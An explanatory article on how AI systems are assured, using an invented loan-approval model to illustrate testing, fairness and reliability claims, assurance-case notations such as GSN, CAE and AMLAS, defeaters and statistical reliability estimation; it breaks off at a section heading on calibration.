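# Assurance of the AI system itself: how fairness, reliability, accountability and explainability are demonstrated

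## What it means to assure an AI system

Assuring an AI system means giving other people good reason to believe specific claims about it, such as that it errs rarely enough for its purpose or that it treats two groups of applicants alike. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the field's international vocabulary standard, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". Under that definition, assurance applies to a particular claim rather than to a system in general. The claim must be a true-or-false statement that sets limits on some property of the system under stated conditions and for a stated time, and outsiders must be able to inspect the grounds for it.

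The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) separates trust, which people may place in a system for any reason, from "justified trust", which rests on reliable evidence. Assurance aims at justified trust but is not a guarantee. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a primer from the British government's defence laboratory, also distinguishes assurance from insurance, which pays out after something has gone wrong. How much assurance a system needs depends on how likely it is to fail, how bad a failure would be, and how widely and for how long people will use it. Dstl considered it still an open question how much assurance is enough for a given level of risk.

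AI assurance draws on three older traditions. Financial audit supplied the word "assurance" and the role of the outside professional who examines an organisation's statements. Accountants are now extending that role to AI. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the American accountants' professional body and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company had joined to offer a certification based on an independent review of the business risk from AI systems. Safety engineering contributed the assurance case, a structured argument that links evidence to a claim. Banking contributed model validation, in which people who did not build a model challenge it before the bank relies on it.

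A hypothetical lender uses a loan-approval model to decide on personal loans. The model takes an applicant's income, debts, years in employment and repayment history, and returns a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability of repayment. Software around the model fetches the credit file, fills in missing fields, and applies a decision rule that approves applications scoring 0.70 or above and declines the rest. A credit-risk manager chose that threshold, and loan officers hear appeals.

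### Where the system ends

The model is the trained component that turns an application into a score. The AI system consists of the model, the software, the data processing and the decision rule. The manager, the loan officers and the lender as a company are not part of the system.

Documents differ in what they count as part of "the system". The *Glossary of Terms* (2024) from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, treats the model as one component of an AI system, much as above. ISO/IEC/IEEE also count the personnel needed to operate and support the system. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) uses three nested levels: the model; the agent, which adds memory, tools and the loop that runs them; and the deployed system, which also includes operators and their organisation.

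The choice of what to assess determines which faults can be found. Suppose a lender's software fills in a missing income as zero. Testing the whole AI system could reveal this, but testing the model alone would not. Neither test would show that loan officers reject every appeal without reading it. Both would also miss an effect that Richard and colleagues describe, in which introducing an AI system changes who decides what, and therefore how well people and the machine perform together, with no change to the technology.

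### Testing, validation, audit and certification

Testing produces evidence. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary standard for testing and certification, defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. Running 1,000 past applications through the invented model and counting the errors is a test. Evaluation, as Richard and colleagues use the word, means judging the resulting data against stated criteria, such as an error limit that the lender set beforehand. Deciding whether to put the system into use is a further step, in which someone, typically from outside the test team, weighs that judgement alongside need, cost and schedule.

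Assurance uses all this but adds an argument for why results from last year's applications should support a claim about next year's. Richard and colleagues warn that claims and evidence without a sound argument between them give only the appearance of assurance. They are writing about military agents, but the warning also applies to the loan model. The evidence for the loan model need not all come from tests. Dstl distinguishes product-based assurance, which examines the finished item, from process-based assurance, which bases confidence on how its makers built it, and expects an assurance case to contain both.

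Validation checks that a model does what its intended use requires, and verification checks that its makers built it to specification. For example, a model built to predict default within twelve months, as specified, could pass verification but fail validation if the loans run for five years. The meanings of these terms vary between fields. ISO/IEC use "validation" for confirming claims about a future use and "verification" for confirming claims about past events or existing results.

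In an audit, someone other than the builders examines a system or its records against stated criteria, though usage varies on who can do this. ISO/IEC allow internal audits, while NTIA reserve the word for independent evaluations. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) borrow a distinction from business accounting. They describe an audit as looking at a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, and assurance as also looking at the process that led to those outcomes, continuing throughout the system's life and including audits. They add that audits tend to be punitive and assurance constructive, which seems more a matter of custom than of definition, and they acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for the whole activity.

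Certification is a formal statement that an object has met specified requirements, made by a third party that is independent of the object's provider and has no interest in it as a user. *What is AI assurance in practice*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), quotes Tim McGarr of the British Standards Institution (BSI), who explains that BSI uses "testing" for products and "certification" for organisations. BSI already certifies organisations against ISO 42001, a standard for how they manage AI. A lender could therefore hold this certificate and still run a model that rejects too many good applicants.

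### Counting right and wrong decisions

A training algorithm builds the invented model from training data, which consists of past loans and a record of whether each borrower repaid. The lender holds back other past loans as test data. Dstl compares using the same data for both to giving a student the exam paper together with the answers. The test loans must resemble the training loans and the cases to come, or the test will measure the model's performance on the wrong kind of loan.

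Here are invented results for 1,000 test loans. "Positive" means the applicant repays, and the model marks an applicant positive by approving the loan.

| | Model approves | Model declines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant repaid | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Applicant defaulted | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Total | 760 | 240 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of applicants who repaid: 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. The true positive rate is the share of those 800 whom the model approved: 720, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of the 200 defaulters whom it approved: 40, or 20%. Precision is the share of the 760 approved applicants who repaid: 720, or about 95%.

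The model gets 880 decisions right, an accuracy of 88%, which is only eight percentage points better than a rule that approved everybody. Accuracy also counts both kinds of error equally, even though they affect different people. The 40 bad approvals lose the lender money, while the 80 wrong refusals mainly harm applicants who would have repaid. Raising the threshold would reduce bad approvals but increase wrong refusals.

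Precision depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose hard times cut the share of applicants who would repay to 50%, and the true and false positive rates somehow stayed put. Among 1,000 new applicants the model would approve 450 who repay and 100 who default, and precision would fall to about 82% with no change in the model. (In practice the other two rates would probably move as well.)

Calibration is how closely a model's scores match actual outcomes. If 60 of the test applicants scored close to 0.80 and 48 of them (80%) repaid, the model is well calibrated in that range. If only 36 (60%) had repaid, the score would overstate their chance of repaying. A lender that sets interest rates from the score would charge them too little, even if every approval and refusal stayed the same.

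The table covers only people who received a loan, because nobody knows whether the applicants the lender refused would have repaid. Real lenders' data has the same gap.

### The four properties

Reliability is the probability that a system performs as required over a stated amount of use under stated conditions. A reliability claim for the invented system might be that each of the next 10,000 applications from salaried adults has at least an 85% chance of the right decision. The 88% from the test supports that claim only to the extent that the new applicants resemble the old ones. *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Levene, Adel and colleagues, 2024), a report from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, uses "reliability" for performance in normal circumstances and "robustness" for good performance under a wide range of conditions, including noisy or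 unexpected inputs.

Fairness, in the same report, means that a system's outputs are free of bias and discrimination. Levene and colleagues concede that people dispute this definition, and they offer two ways to make it more specific. Disparate treatment occurs when a model approves a man but refuses a woman with an otherwise identical application. Disparate impact occurs when a model's outputs systematically disadvantage one group more often than another. The invented lender could check for disparate impact by producing the table above separately for each group, but it would still have to decide which rates should match.

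Explainability is the degree to which people can understand why a system produced a given output. Levene and colleagues distinguish it from interpretability, which concerns how the model works inside, and stress that an explanation depends on who receives it. A clinician may understand an explanation of a diagnosis that means nothing to the patient. A refused applicant may want to know that high debts led to the refusal, while a developer may want to know the effect of every input. Often a separate method produces the explanation after the fact, and the result can be easy to follow but misdescribe what the model did. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the output.

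The NTIA defines accountability as a process of holding entities answerable for the risks and harms of the AI systems they develop or deploy.

An assessor can examine reliability, fairness and explainability by studying the system. Accountability is different in kind, because a model cannot justify a refusal to an ombudsman, accept blame or pay compensation. Levene and colleagues therefore class it as a social principle, concerned with who is responsible for a system's outputs. NTIA separates "accountability inputs", the information and evaluations that help to identify who is responsible, from the consequences that regulators, courts and markets impose, and assurance of the system can supply only the inputs.

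Assurance can show that an AI system's decisions are traceable and that named people answer for them. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct from records how a decision was made and who was responsible for each step. If a lender's system refused an applicant, for example, the lender's records would need to contain the inputs, the model version, the score, the threshold then in force, and the names of the manager who set the threshold and the officer who hears the appeal. But even complete records do not make anyone answer for the decision. If the officer has no power to reverse a refusal, the applicant can find out who was responsible but cannot get the decision overturned on appeal.

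### Why learned models are harder to assure than ordinary software

Engineers of ordinary software start from a specification. They break each general requirement into more precise ones until every piece of code has a requirement that a test can check, then use the test results to argue that the program meets the original specification. According to Dstl, the link between requirements and tests is much less direct for a learned model because people use machine learning for problems they cannot state exactly, so the requirements are often vague from the start. Nobody at the invented lender can write down in full what makes an applicant creditworthy, or the lender could program that rule directly. The training data and the loss function, which is the formula the training algorithm uses to rank possible models, stand in for part of the missing specification.

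Because the model learns its behaviour from data, it also learns from errors in the data. If a payments failure led the invented lender to record hundreds of punctual borrowers in one town as defaulters, the model would learn to give lower scores to applicants from that town. A reviewer could read every line of the software without finding a mistake. The model can also learn patterns that are real but unwanted, such as past discrimination by sex or ethnicity.

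A single wrong answer is also weaker evidence of a defect in an AI model than in conventional software. Levene and colleagues give the example of a program that sorts numbers, which has one correct result, so any other result reveals a bug. A model is judged by the proportion of its decisions that are correct, so one wrong refusal does not invalidate it. Developers also have no obvious way to repair the model. They cannot trace the 80 wrong refusals in the table to a line of code and correct it, and retraining the model may fix some of them while creating others.

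A reviewer can sometimes read a model's logic. If the invented lender chose a scorecard with a handful of weights, a reviewer could follow every decision by hand, although the weights would still come from the data. This is not possible with a large neural network. Test thoroughness is usually measured by code coverage, the percentage of a program's code that the tests execute, but Levene and colleagues point out that this measure does not suit AI systems. They also found no conclusive evidence that the proposed substitute, counting the artificial neurons that the tests activate, works well enough. Richard and colleagues note that even the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, cannot interpret the models' internal mechanisms, so evaluators mostly watch how a model behaves on inputs they choose, and some failures come to light only after deployment.

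The AI system being tested may also change. According to *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for businesses, the same evaluation of the same system can return different scores on different days, and a system that passes today may fail tomorrow because the provider has quietly updated the underlying model. An agent that keeps a memory changes just by being used. The invented loan model gives the same score to the same application until the lender retrains it, but its applicants change, so a test result describes one version of the model and the applicants of one period.

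## Turning a property into a claim that evidence can support

Nobody can test the statement "the loan model is fair" without knowing which version of the model it refers to, which applicants it covers, and how large a difference between groups still counts as fair. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the US Defense Department, starts every case from the standard claim that a system kept to a defined scope will do what it is meant to do, and create no unacceptable risks, at every stage of its life. To test that claim for a particular system, someone still has to write down the scope, the intended outcomes and the risks that count as unacceptable.

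The invented lender might write:

> The true positive rate for women will be at most five percentage points below the rate for men when the lender uses version 3.2 of the loan model, with a threshold of 0.70, to decide personal loans for salaried adults who apply during 2027. The lender is 95% confident of this.

If the claim left out the version, the lender could retrain the model and go on citing the old result. Without the population, a result for salaried adults might be mistaken for one about the self-employed. The true positive rate is one of several fairness measures that can give conflicting results. A reliability claim needs the same parts. For example, the lender might claim, again with 95% confidence, that at least 85% of this version's decisions on these applicants will be right.

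The confidence level can determine whether a test supports the claim. Suppose the 800 people who repaid in the earlier test were 500 men and 300 women, and the model approved 455 of the men (91%) and 265 of the women (about 88%). The gap is 2.7 points, well under five. But because the sample of 300 women is small, the true gap could plausibly be as wide as six points, so this test does not support the claim at 95% confidence. If the lender tested four times as many loans and found the same rates, the upper limit would fall to about 4.5 points, and the test would support the claim.

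### The parts of an assurance case

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) traces the assurance case to the 1970s, when "structured safety cases" first required an explicit argument linking a system's design and tests to its safety. The two common notations for laying out this argument formally, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), emerged in the 1990s. Both draw the argument as a tree with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

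Here is one branch of the invented lender's case in both vocabularies.

| Part | GSN | CAE | Invented loan case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim | Goal | Claim | The gap will be at most five points in 2027 |
| Scope and definitions | Context | Wording of the claim | Version 3.2; what counts as "salaried" and "repaid" |
| Sub-claims | Goals | Claims | A: the test loans resemble 2027 applications. B: the gap on the test loans is under five points, with 95% confidence. C: the lender tested the version it runs |
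| Reasoning | Strategy | Argument | If A, B and C hold, the test result carries over to next year's decisions |
| Evidence | Solution | Evidence | A comparison of test loans with recent applications; results on 4,000 loans; the software release record |
| Assumption | Assumption | Side claim | Repayment records are equally accurate for men and women |
| Reason for a choice | Justification | Text attached to the argument | Why this measure, and why five points |

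The notations differ mostly in vocabulary. GSN has separate boxes for context, assumptions and justifications, and marks undeveloped parts with a small diamond. CAE has three kinds of box and puts assumptions into side claims, which are extra conditions that a step of reasoning needs.

The argument is the easiest part to neglect. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a rule that connects what people know or assume to the claim they are investigating. Bloomfield and Rushby want that rule to be deductive wherever possible, so that if the sub-claims are true, the claim above them must be true. In current practice, many steps are only inductive, meaning that the sub-claims make the claim likely but not certain.

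The loan branch is inductive because A, B and C could all hold and the claim could still fail. This could happen, for instance, if the software around the model began to handle part-time workers' incomes differently and most of those workers were women. To make the step deductive, the lender would have to add a side claim that nothing else can make the claim fail, and find evidence for it. For the early stages of a project, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a placeholder side claim, "something missing here", so that nobody forgets the gap.

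They also recommend building a case from only five kinds of step. Evidence incorporation attaches a result to a claim. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, such as one claim per region. Calculation works out one value from others. Substitution swaps a claim about one thing for one about another, as when test loans stand in for future loans. Concretion replaces a vague statement with a precise one. Replacing "the model is fair" with "the gap is at most five points" is a concretion, and the lender has to defend it like any other step.

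### The six stages of AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, University of York, 2021) sets out a way to build such a case while the model is being developed. The method is for safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars and diagnostic tools, and mainly covers models trained on labelled examples before deployment.

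| Stage | Takes in | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the whole system; descriptions of the system, its environment and the learned component | Safety requirements for the component |
| 2. Requirements | The component's safety requirements | Measurable requirements for the model; results of checking them |
| 3. Data | The model's requirements | Data requirements and their justification; development, internal test and verification data; a log of how the team made them; results of checking them |
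| 4. Learning | The model's requirements; development and internal test data | The model; internal test results; a log of design choices |
| 5. Verification | The model; its requirements; verification data | Verification results; a log of the tests and of how the team kept the data from the developers |
| 6. Deployment | The model; system safety requirements; descriptions of the system and environment; operating scenarios | Results of testing the whole system; a log of expected errors |

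Each stage also starts with an argument pattern, a reusable GSN outline with blanks, and ends when the team has filled it in. The completed arguments form the safety case for the component. The stages can repeat. For example, if verification fails, the team may go back to collect more data or rewrite the requirements.

Stage 2 turns a property into something testable. In the guidance's example, a car must identify pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away. The model draws boxes around objects in an image and does not represent crossings, so the requirement becomes that no box may be more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. Someone then has to check that a model meeting this rule would make the car safe, because otherwise a perfect score on box size proves little about safety. Hawkins and colleagues suggest using expert review or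 simulation for this check.

The verification data in stage 3 come from people whose task is to find realistic ways to break the model. Developers must not see these data, because a developer who knows which example fails can find a model that handles that example but still has the wider fault.

AMLAS relies on risk targets set outside the method, and its top-level argument includes an explicit assumption that the component's safety requirements are correct. A lender that used the method would have to consider harms such as wrongful refusals and unaffordable loans instead of accidents, and decide for itself how much of each kind of harm it could accept.

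The 2021 text was a first version, which its authors planned to test in case studies. Related work has since extended the approach beyond safety. *Fair by design* (Kaas, Burr and colleagues, 2024), co-written by AMLAS author Ibrahim Habli, builds a fairness argument for a medical tool. *E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) adapts a forerunner of AMLAS to ethical requirements such as explainability. That forerunner is a set of argument patterns published in 2020 by five of the six AMLAS authors.

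### From safety to fairness and explanation

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), recommends the same form to organisations that have to explain AI decisions. In the ICO's *Annexe 5*, the case has a goal such as fairness at the top, and the claims below it name properties the system needs to reach that goal. One example claim is that target variables or their proxies "do not reflect underlying structural biases or discrimination". The target variable is what the model learns to predict, which for the loan model is the record of repayment. The lender would need to argue, for example, that its staff had not been quicker to record women's late payments as defaults than men's, and to produce documents showing how it checked. The ICO also proposes a plain summary for the person affected, the full argument for experts and auditors, and a restricted store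 for sensitive evidence.

Kaas and colleagues use a method called Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance, which the Alan Turing Institute supports with an open-source tool. They argue that a statistical measure alone cannot support a claim of fairness. Developers can meet some measures artificially, by selecting people from one group until the rates match. Measures of patient outcomes also leave out other people, such as doctors who may take the blame when a tool makes a mistake.

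Their example is a tool that predicts whether patients with type 2 diabetes are at high risk of hypertension. They attach sub-claims to every stage from planning to retirement, for instance that a suitable team cleaned the data and that clinicians received proper training. Reviewing the tool's history this way revealed choices that still needed to be justified. The developers had filled gaps in patients' records with averages from other patients, picked types of model because they were popular, and used a software package's default performance measures.

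This catches problems that a comparison of error rates would miss. But much of the suggested evidence concerns process, and linking process to outcome needs a separate argument. Minutes can show that a diverse team met, but not that the tool became fairer as a result. One of the conditions in the case, "appropriately diverse", also has no threshold.

Zhou and Chen use a hazard analysis from safety engineering to work backwards from a loss that stakeholders would not accept, such as users no longer being able to get an understandable reason for a decision. A wrong explanation could cause this loss, and might itself result from an unsuitable explanation method, wrong settings or inappropriate data. From this analysis they derive requirements, each paired with a way to check it. For example, the system should display how faithful its explanations are, with an algorithm to evaluate this. The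 data used in that evaluation should also resemble real inputs.

The chain shows why each requirement is there. However, the requirement to display faithfulness sets no minimum score, so a system that displayed a very low one would still meet it. Zhou and Chen also describe using their platform on a tool that shortlists job applicants, but they report no measurements from it.

### The UK airspace twin, and where thresholds come from

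Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) report a more developed case in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*. Their team, from the Alan Turing Institute and the air traffic service NATS, has built a digital twin of UK airspace, a simulation that uses real radar, flight and weather data, in which researchers train and test AI air traffic controllers. The top claim is that the twin is accurate and faithful enough for its intended uses. Six context entries define the terms, limiting the real airspace to the en route sectors of London Area Control, between 19,500 and 66,000 feet, and the intended use to training and testing AI agents.

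The eleven main sub-claims are grouped into four strands of argument, ordered as data moves through the system. The team first compares the data pipeline with the real world, then the simulation's replay of past flights with the pipeline's data, then predicted flight paths with the replay. Finally, it examines the connection to the AI controllers. Each strand depends on the one before it. This order helps the team locate errors, because a fault that already appears in the replay cannot come from the predictor.

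"Accurate enough" needs a threshold in each strand, and the team justifies these in different ways:

- A language model, GPT-5, writes practice scenarios from a prompt that specifies, for example, the number of aircraft and routes. The team requires a perfect score on its basic benchmarks, on the grounds that this is both necessary and achievable. GPT-5 reached it after automated feedback pointed out its mistakes.
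- The predictor's average flight paths must at least be more accurate than those of the industry's standard model.
- An AI controller must always keep aircraft safely separated. On other measures it should match experienced human controllers.
- For the spread of predicted descents by Boeing 737-800s, there is no fixed threshold. The team measured the largest difference between the predicted and real cumulative distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1, and got values from 0.145 to 0.159. As a starting point, it judges whether the distributions look similar and whether its own model is improving.

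A reader therefore cannot tell whether 0.159 is a pass, so that part of the claim is not yet testable. Keane and colleagues present the case as an outline of the evidence they still have to produce, and do not claim to have assured the twin.

Most of these justifications fit the sources that Hawkins and colleagues list for deciding what risk is acceptable: the performance of an existing system, existing standards, and the views of experts and users, including their understanding of the law. They give the example of an eye-disease model that its makers compared with eight specialists. The model misclassified urgent cases as routine 13 times, and one specialist did so 20 times.

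Comparison with current practice is probably the easiest of these to defend, but Lee and colleagues point out that many of the human or automated systems used as baselines never went through formal certification. If the invented lender's human underwriters had a gap of nine points between men and women, a limit of five would be an improvement, but not necessarily acceptable.

### Attacking the loan branch

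A defeater is a recorded reason why the argument might fail. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish undercutting defeaters, which leave the claim without enough support, from rebutting defeaters, which are evidence that the claim is false. A gap of nine points in a fresh sample of loans would rebut the lender's claim. The three attacks below undercut the case, so the lender could no longer justify the claim even though it might still be true.

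**The test set is unrepresentative.** Suppose nearly all the women in the 4,000 test loans worked full-time, but a quarter of the women now applying work part-time. Sub-claim A then fails, however large the test set is. Under AMLAS, data should be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. It cites a DeepMind kidney model for which 93.6% of the patients in the data were male, although doctors would use the model for both sexes. The lender could test its model on more loans to part-time workers, or narrow the claim to full-time employees and send everyone else to a loan officer.

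**Nobody has justified the threshold.** Suppose the credit-risk manager chose five points after seeing a test result with an upper limit of 4.5. The arithmetic in sub-claim B would still be correct, but nothing would justify defining "fair" as "at most five points", because the manager would presumably have picked six if the test had required it. The manager could better defend the threshold by setting it before the test and giving a reason that does not depend on the result, such as legal advice or consultation with applicants.

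**The evidence is about an older version.** Suppose the lender tested version 3.1 and then retrained the model. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a similar case and suggest asking how well the evidence separates the claim from its opposite. One measure, which they take from the philosophers Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | not c) the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. If a pass by version 3.1 has no bearing on version 3.2, the two probabilities are equal, say 0.8 each, and the evidence scores 0. If the versions are so alike that the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3, it scores 0.5. Bloomfield and Rushby do not recommend putting actual numbers on most evidence. They think rough judgements of low, medium and high are enough to expose a test result that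 would look the same whether or not the claim was true.

A lender that relied on another company's model might not know that the version had changed. Kapusta and colleagues make a system's assured status depend on repeated checks at set intervals or after particular events.

Once a defeater is recorded, the case's authors must address it. They can show that it is mistaken, or change the system or the case so that it no longer applies. If they can do neither, they may be able to restate it as a residual doubt, a known risk that someone consciously accepts. *Assurance 2.0* treats a belief as justified only when its holders have dealt with every doubt they have identified and no remaining credible doubt would change the conclusion. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies this standard to a published case about cyber misuse, which includes the claim that monitoring detects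 all novel attacks within a day. The case includes a defeater against that claim but no explanation of whether it will be mitigated or accepted as a residual doubt. If such a doubt is significant and nobody can remove or reduce it, the whole case has failed. The method leaves practitioners to decide how much confidence is enough.

### Do authors only confirm what they already believe?

People usually write an assurance case because they want to put a system into use, so they have a motive to notice the evidence that favours it. Some critics consider this confirmation bias endemic to assurance cases. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists possible personal bias among the defeaters that authors should consider.

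Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the danger is real. They consider competent outside reviewers a good defence, but reviewers are usually involved only occasionally, and mostly towards the end. They therefore propose building challenges into every step. Weighing evidence against the opposite claim reveals results that would have looked the same either way, and requiring deductive steps leaves less room for hidden doubts. They also require a systematic search for defeaters, with a record kept much as safety engineers keep a hazard log. One search method is to write a counter-case, a full argument that the top claim is false.

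*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) classifies the defeaters found in published safety cases to help with the search, but the scheme has not yet been tested with users.

These measures make bias harder to hide, but I don't expect them to remove it, because the same people may still be doing the searching. The invented lender's developers could fill the log with defeaters that they already know how to answer. A counter-case is probably more useful when its author has no stake in the launch. Similarly, AMLAS says that the more critical the model is, the more independent its testers should be from its developers, and that they should belong to a different organisation if necessary. The lender's loan officers who hear appeals would be good candidates to write the counter-case, because they see applicants whom the model may have been wrong to refuse.

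## Estimating how often a model fails

The invented lender claims with 95% confidence that its system will get at most 15% of decisions wrong, and its test on 1,000 past loans found a failure rate of 12%. A different set of 1,000 loans would have given a slightly different figure, so the lender needs to know how far the true rate could plausibly be from 12%.

A confidence interval gives such a range. If n independent tests produce an observed failure rate p̂, an approximate 95% interval is

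p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

For the loans, the square root is about 0.0103, and the interval runs from 10% to 14%. If the lender repeated the test many times with fresh samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. This interval lies below 15%, so the test supports the claim. Testing four times as many loans would halve the width of the interval.

### Testing on the cases the system will meet

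The formula works only if the tests are independent and drawn from the operational profile, which describes the kinds of input the system will receive in use and how often each occurs. Engineers call this operational testing.

Suppose 900 of the test loans went to full-time workers and 100 to part-time workers, and the system got 90 of the first group wrong (10%) and 30 of the second (30%). If three in ten of next year's applicants work part-time, the expected failure rate is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 30% = 16%. The claim would then be false even though the model had not changed. The lender can reweight its results like this when it knows the new mix, but its estimate for part-time workers comes from only 100 loans and has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. Reweighting also cannot correct for a distribution shift that nobody foresees.

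The test loans may also not be independent. If a factory closes and 50 of its workers default, their loans provide less evidence than 50 independent loans would, so the interval will be too narrow. Developers create a similar problem when they try many versions of a model on the same test loans and report the best result, because that result is probably partly due to luck.

### When a test finds no failures

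The formula breaks down if the test finds no failures, because it then gives an interval of zero width around zero. A different calculation is needed. If the true failure rate is p, the probability that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. The tester rules out every value of p that would have made a clean run less than 5% likely. The highest value left satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

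The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n this upper bound is roughly 3/n. About 3,000 tests without a failure therefore support a failure rate under 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, and about 3 million support a rate under 1 in a million.

Good systems often fail this kind of test. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000 meets a target of 1 in 1,000, but has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 tests without a failure. The tester could plan a longer run of tests that allows for one failure, which raises the upper limit to about 4.7/n and the number of tests needed to about 4,700. If the developers repair the fault instead, the count restarts from zero because the repaired system is a new version.

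### Why testing alone cannot show very low rates

Some software needs to be far more reliable than this. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered systems such as flight controls, for which the usual target was a probability of failure between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion over one to ten hours. A system with a 1 in a billion chance of failing in ten hours would fail about once in 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, on average, to produce one failure. Using the zero-failure bound would require about three times as many hours of testing.

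Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment with six programs to test whether developers could save time by repairing faults as they find them and extending the trend. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after one repair to 0.0008 after six. A system that handles ten inputs a second would need a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. On the fitted trend, developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach that level, and waiting for the last of them to appear would take 340,000 years. Another shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. This multiplies reliability only if the versions fail independently, and no feasible experiment could confirm that they do at such low rates.

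The exception is a system that makes decisions rarely but can be tested quickly. If it handled one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the same calculation would give 16 days. The invented loan system could score millions of applications overnight, but a test also needs the right answer, and the lender doesn't learn whether a borrower has repaid a five-year loan until the five years are up.

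*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) applies the argument to AI. It starts from the rule of thumb that after n hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another n failure-free hours is about even. Regulators still certify airliners to a critical failure rate of about one in a billion per hour because testing is only part of the evidence. If careful design and review have made engineers 95% confident that the software has no dangerous faults, they can expect another 10n failure-free hours after the first n. So 10,000 hours of failure-free testing can support 100,000 hours of early service, and the record from that service can support the next period.

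AI components may not qualify for this discount. The engineers' prior confidence comes from knowing why a system works, and they can learn little about that from a network's millions of learned weights. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* reached a similar conclusion about software in general, that people can scientifically justify claiming only "relatively modest" reliability. This limit is a serious obstacle for a self-driving car, though not for a claim such as the lender's 15%.

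### Dividing the inputs into cells

Ordinary testing records one pass or fail for each input. A model that classifies a photograph correctly may still get it wrong after a tiny change to the pixels, and the single pass would not reveal this. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, propose a reliability assessment model that also tests the surroundings of each input. It estimates the probability λ that a classifier will get the next random input wrong:

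λ = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ

The sum runs over small cells that together make up the whole input space. Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the classifier misclassifies an input from that cell. The earlier calculation for full-time and part-time workers is the same sum with two very large cells.

The method has four steps:

1. Divide the input space into cells smaller than the shortest distance between two examples with different labels, so that a single label should be right throughout each cell.
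2. Estimate how often inputs will fall in each cell, by smoothing the collected data into a continuous distribution.
3. Run the model on random points from each cell and count the errors. If a cell contains no collected data, take the model's own majority answer as the right one. If it contains examples with two different labels, assume that the model fails everywhere in it.
4. Add up the weighted failure rates, and combine the uncertainty in all the estimates into an upper limit on λ.

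In a demonstration, a model sorts points on a square into two classes. The closest pair of points with different labels is 0.004013 apart, so Dong and colleagues divide the square into 62,500 cells with sides of 0.004. The average failure rate per cell is 0.30%. Weighting each cell by how often its inputs occur in use raises the rate to 0.49%, because the errors cluster along the boundary between the classes, where inputs are also common.

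The model's ordinary test error is 1.8%, nearly four times the weighted estimate. Dong and colleagues take the low cell failure rates as a sign that the model is robust to small changes. Step 3 may account for part of the difference, because the method counts no errors in an empty cell if the model gives the same wrong answer throughout it. The published upper limit of 0.49% is almost identical to the estimate, but the paper's own formula would give about 0.9% using the variance in the same table, unless the number listed as the variance is really a standard deviation.

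The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values in each input, so testing every cell is impossible for images. Dong and colleagues compress each 256-by-256-pixel image from a simulated underwater vehicle to eight numbers and estimate the operational profile from those. They then test a random sample of small regions around real images.

The method relies on seven assumptions, most of which Dong and colleagues accept may fail in practice.

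| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Inputs with different labels lie at least a certain distance apart, and the data reveal that distance | Later data may include a closer pair |
| The collected data match the operational profile | Developers often balance training data so that rare classes appear as often as common ones |
| One label is right for every input in a cell | The cell may cross a boundary between classes |
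| The model does better than random guessing in every cell | It may be badly wrong throughout some region |
| Inputs are equally likely anywhere within a cell | Natural variation, such as lighting, may favour some of them |
| The estimates for different cells are independent | This is hard to justify and mainly keeps the mathematics manageable |
| For images, most of the uncertainty comes from which regions the tester happens to sample | The estimates of use and failure may themselves be poor |

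A minimum distance between classes makes sense for photographs, since changing a few pixels does not turn a stop sign into a parking sign. The invented loans have no such distance, because two applicants with identical records may apply on the same day, and one may repay while the other defaults. No cell is small enough to have a single right answer, so the lender would have to use ordinary operational testing.

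### Measuring calibration

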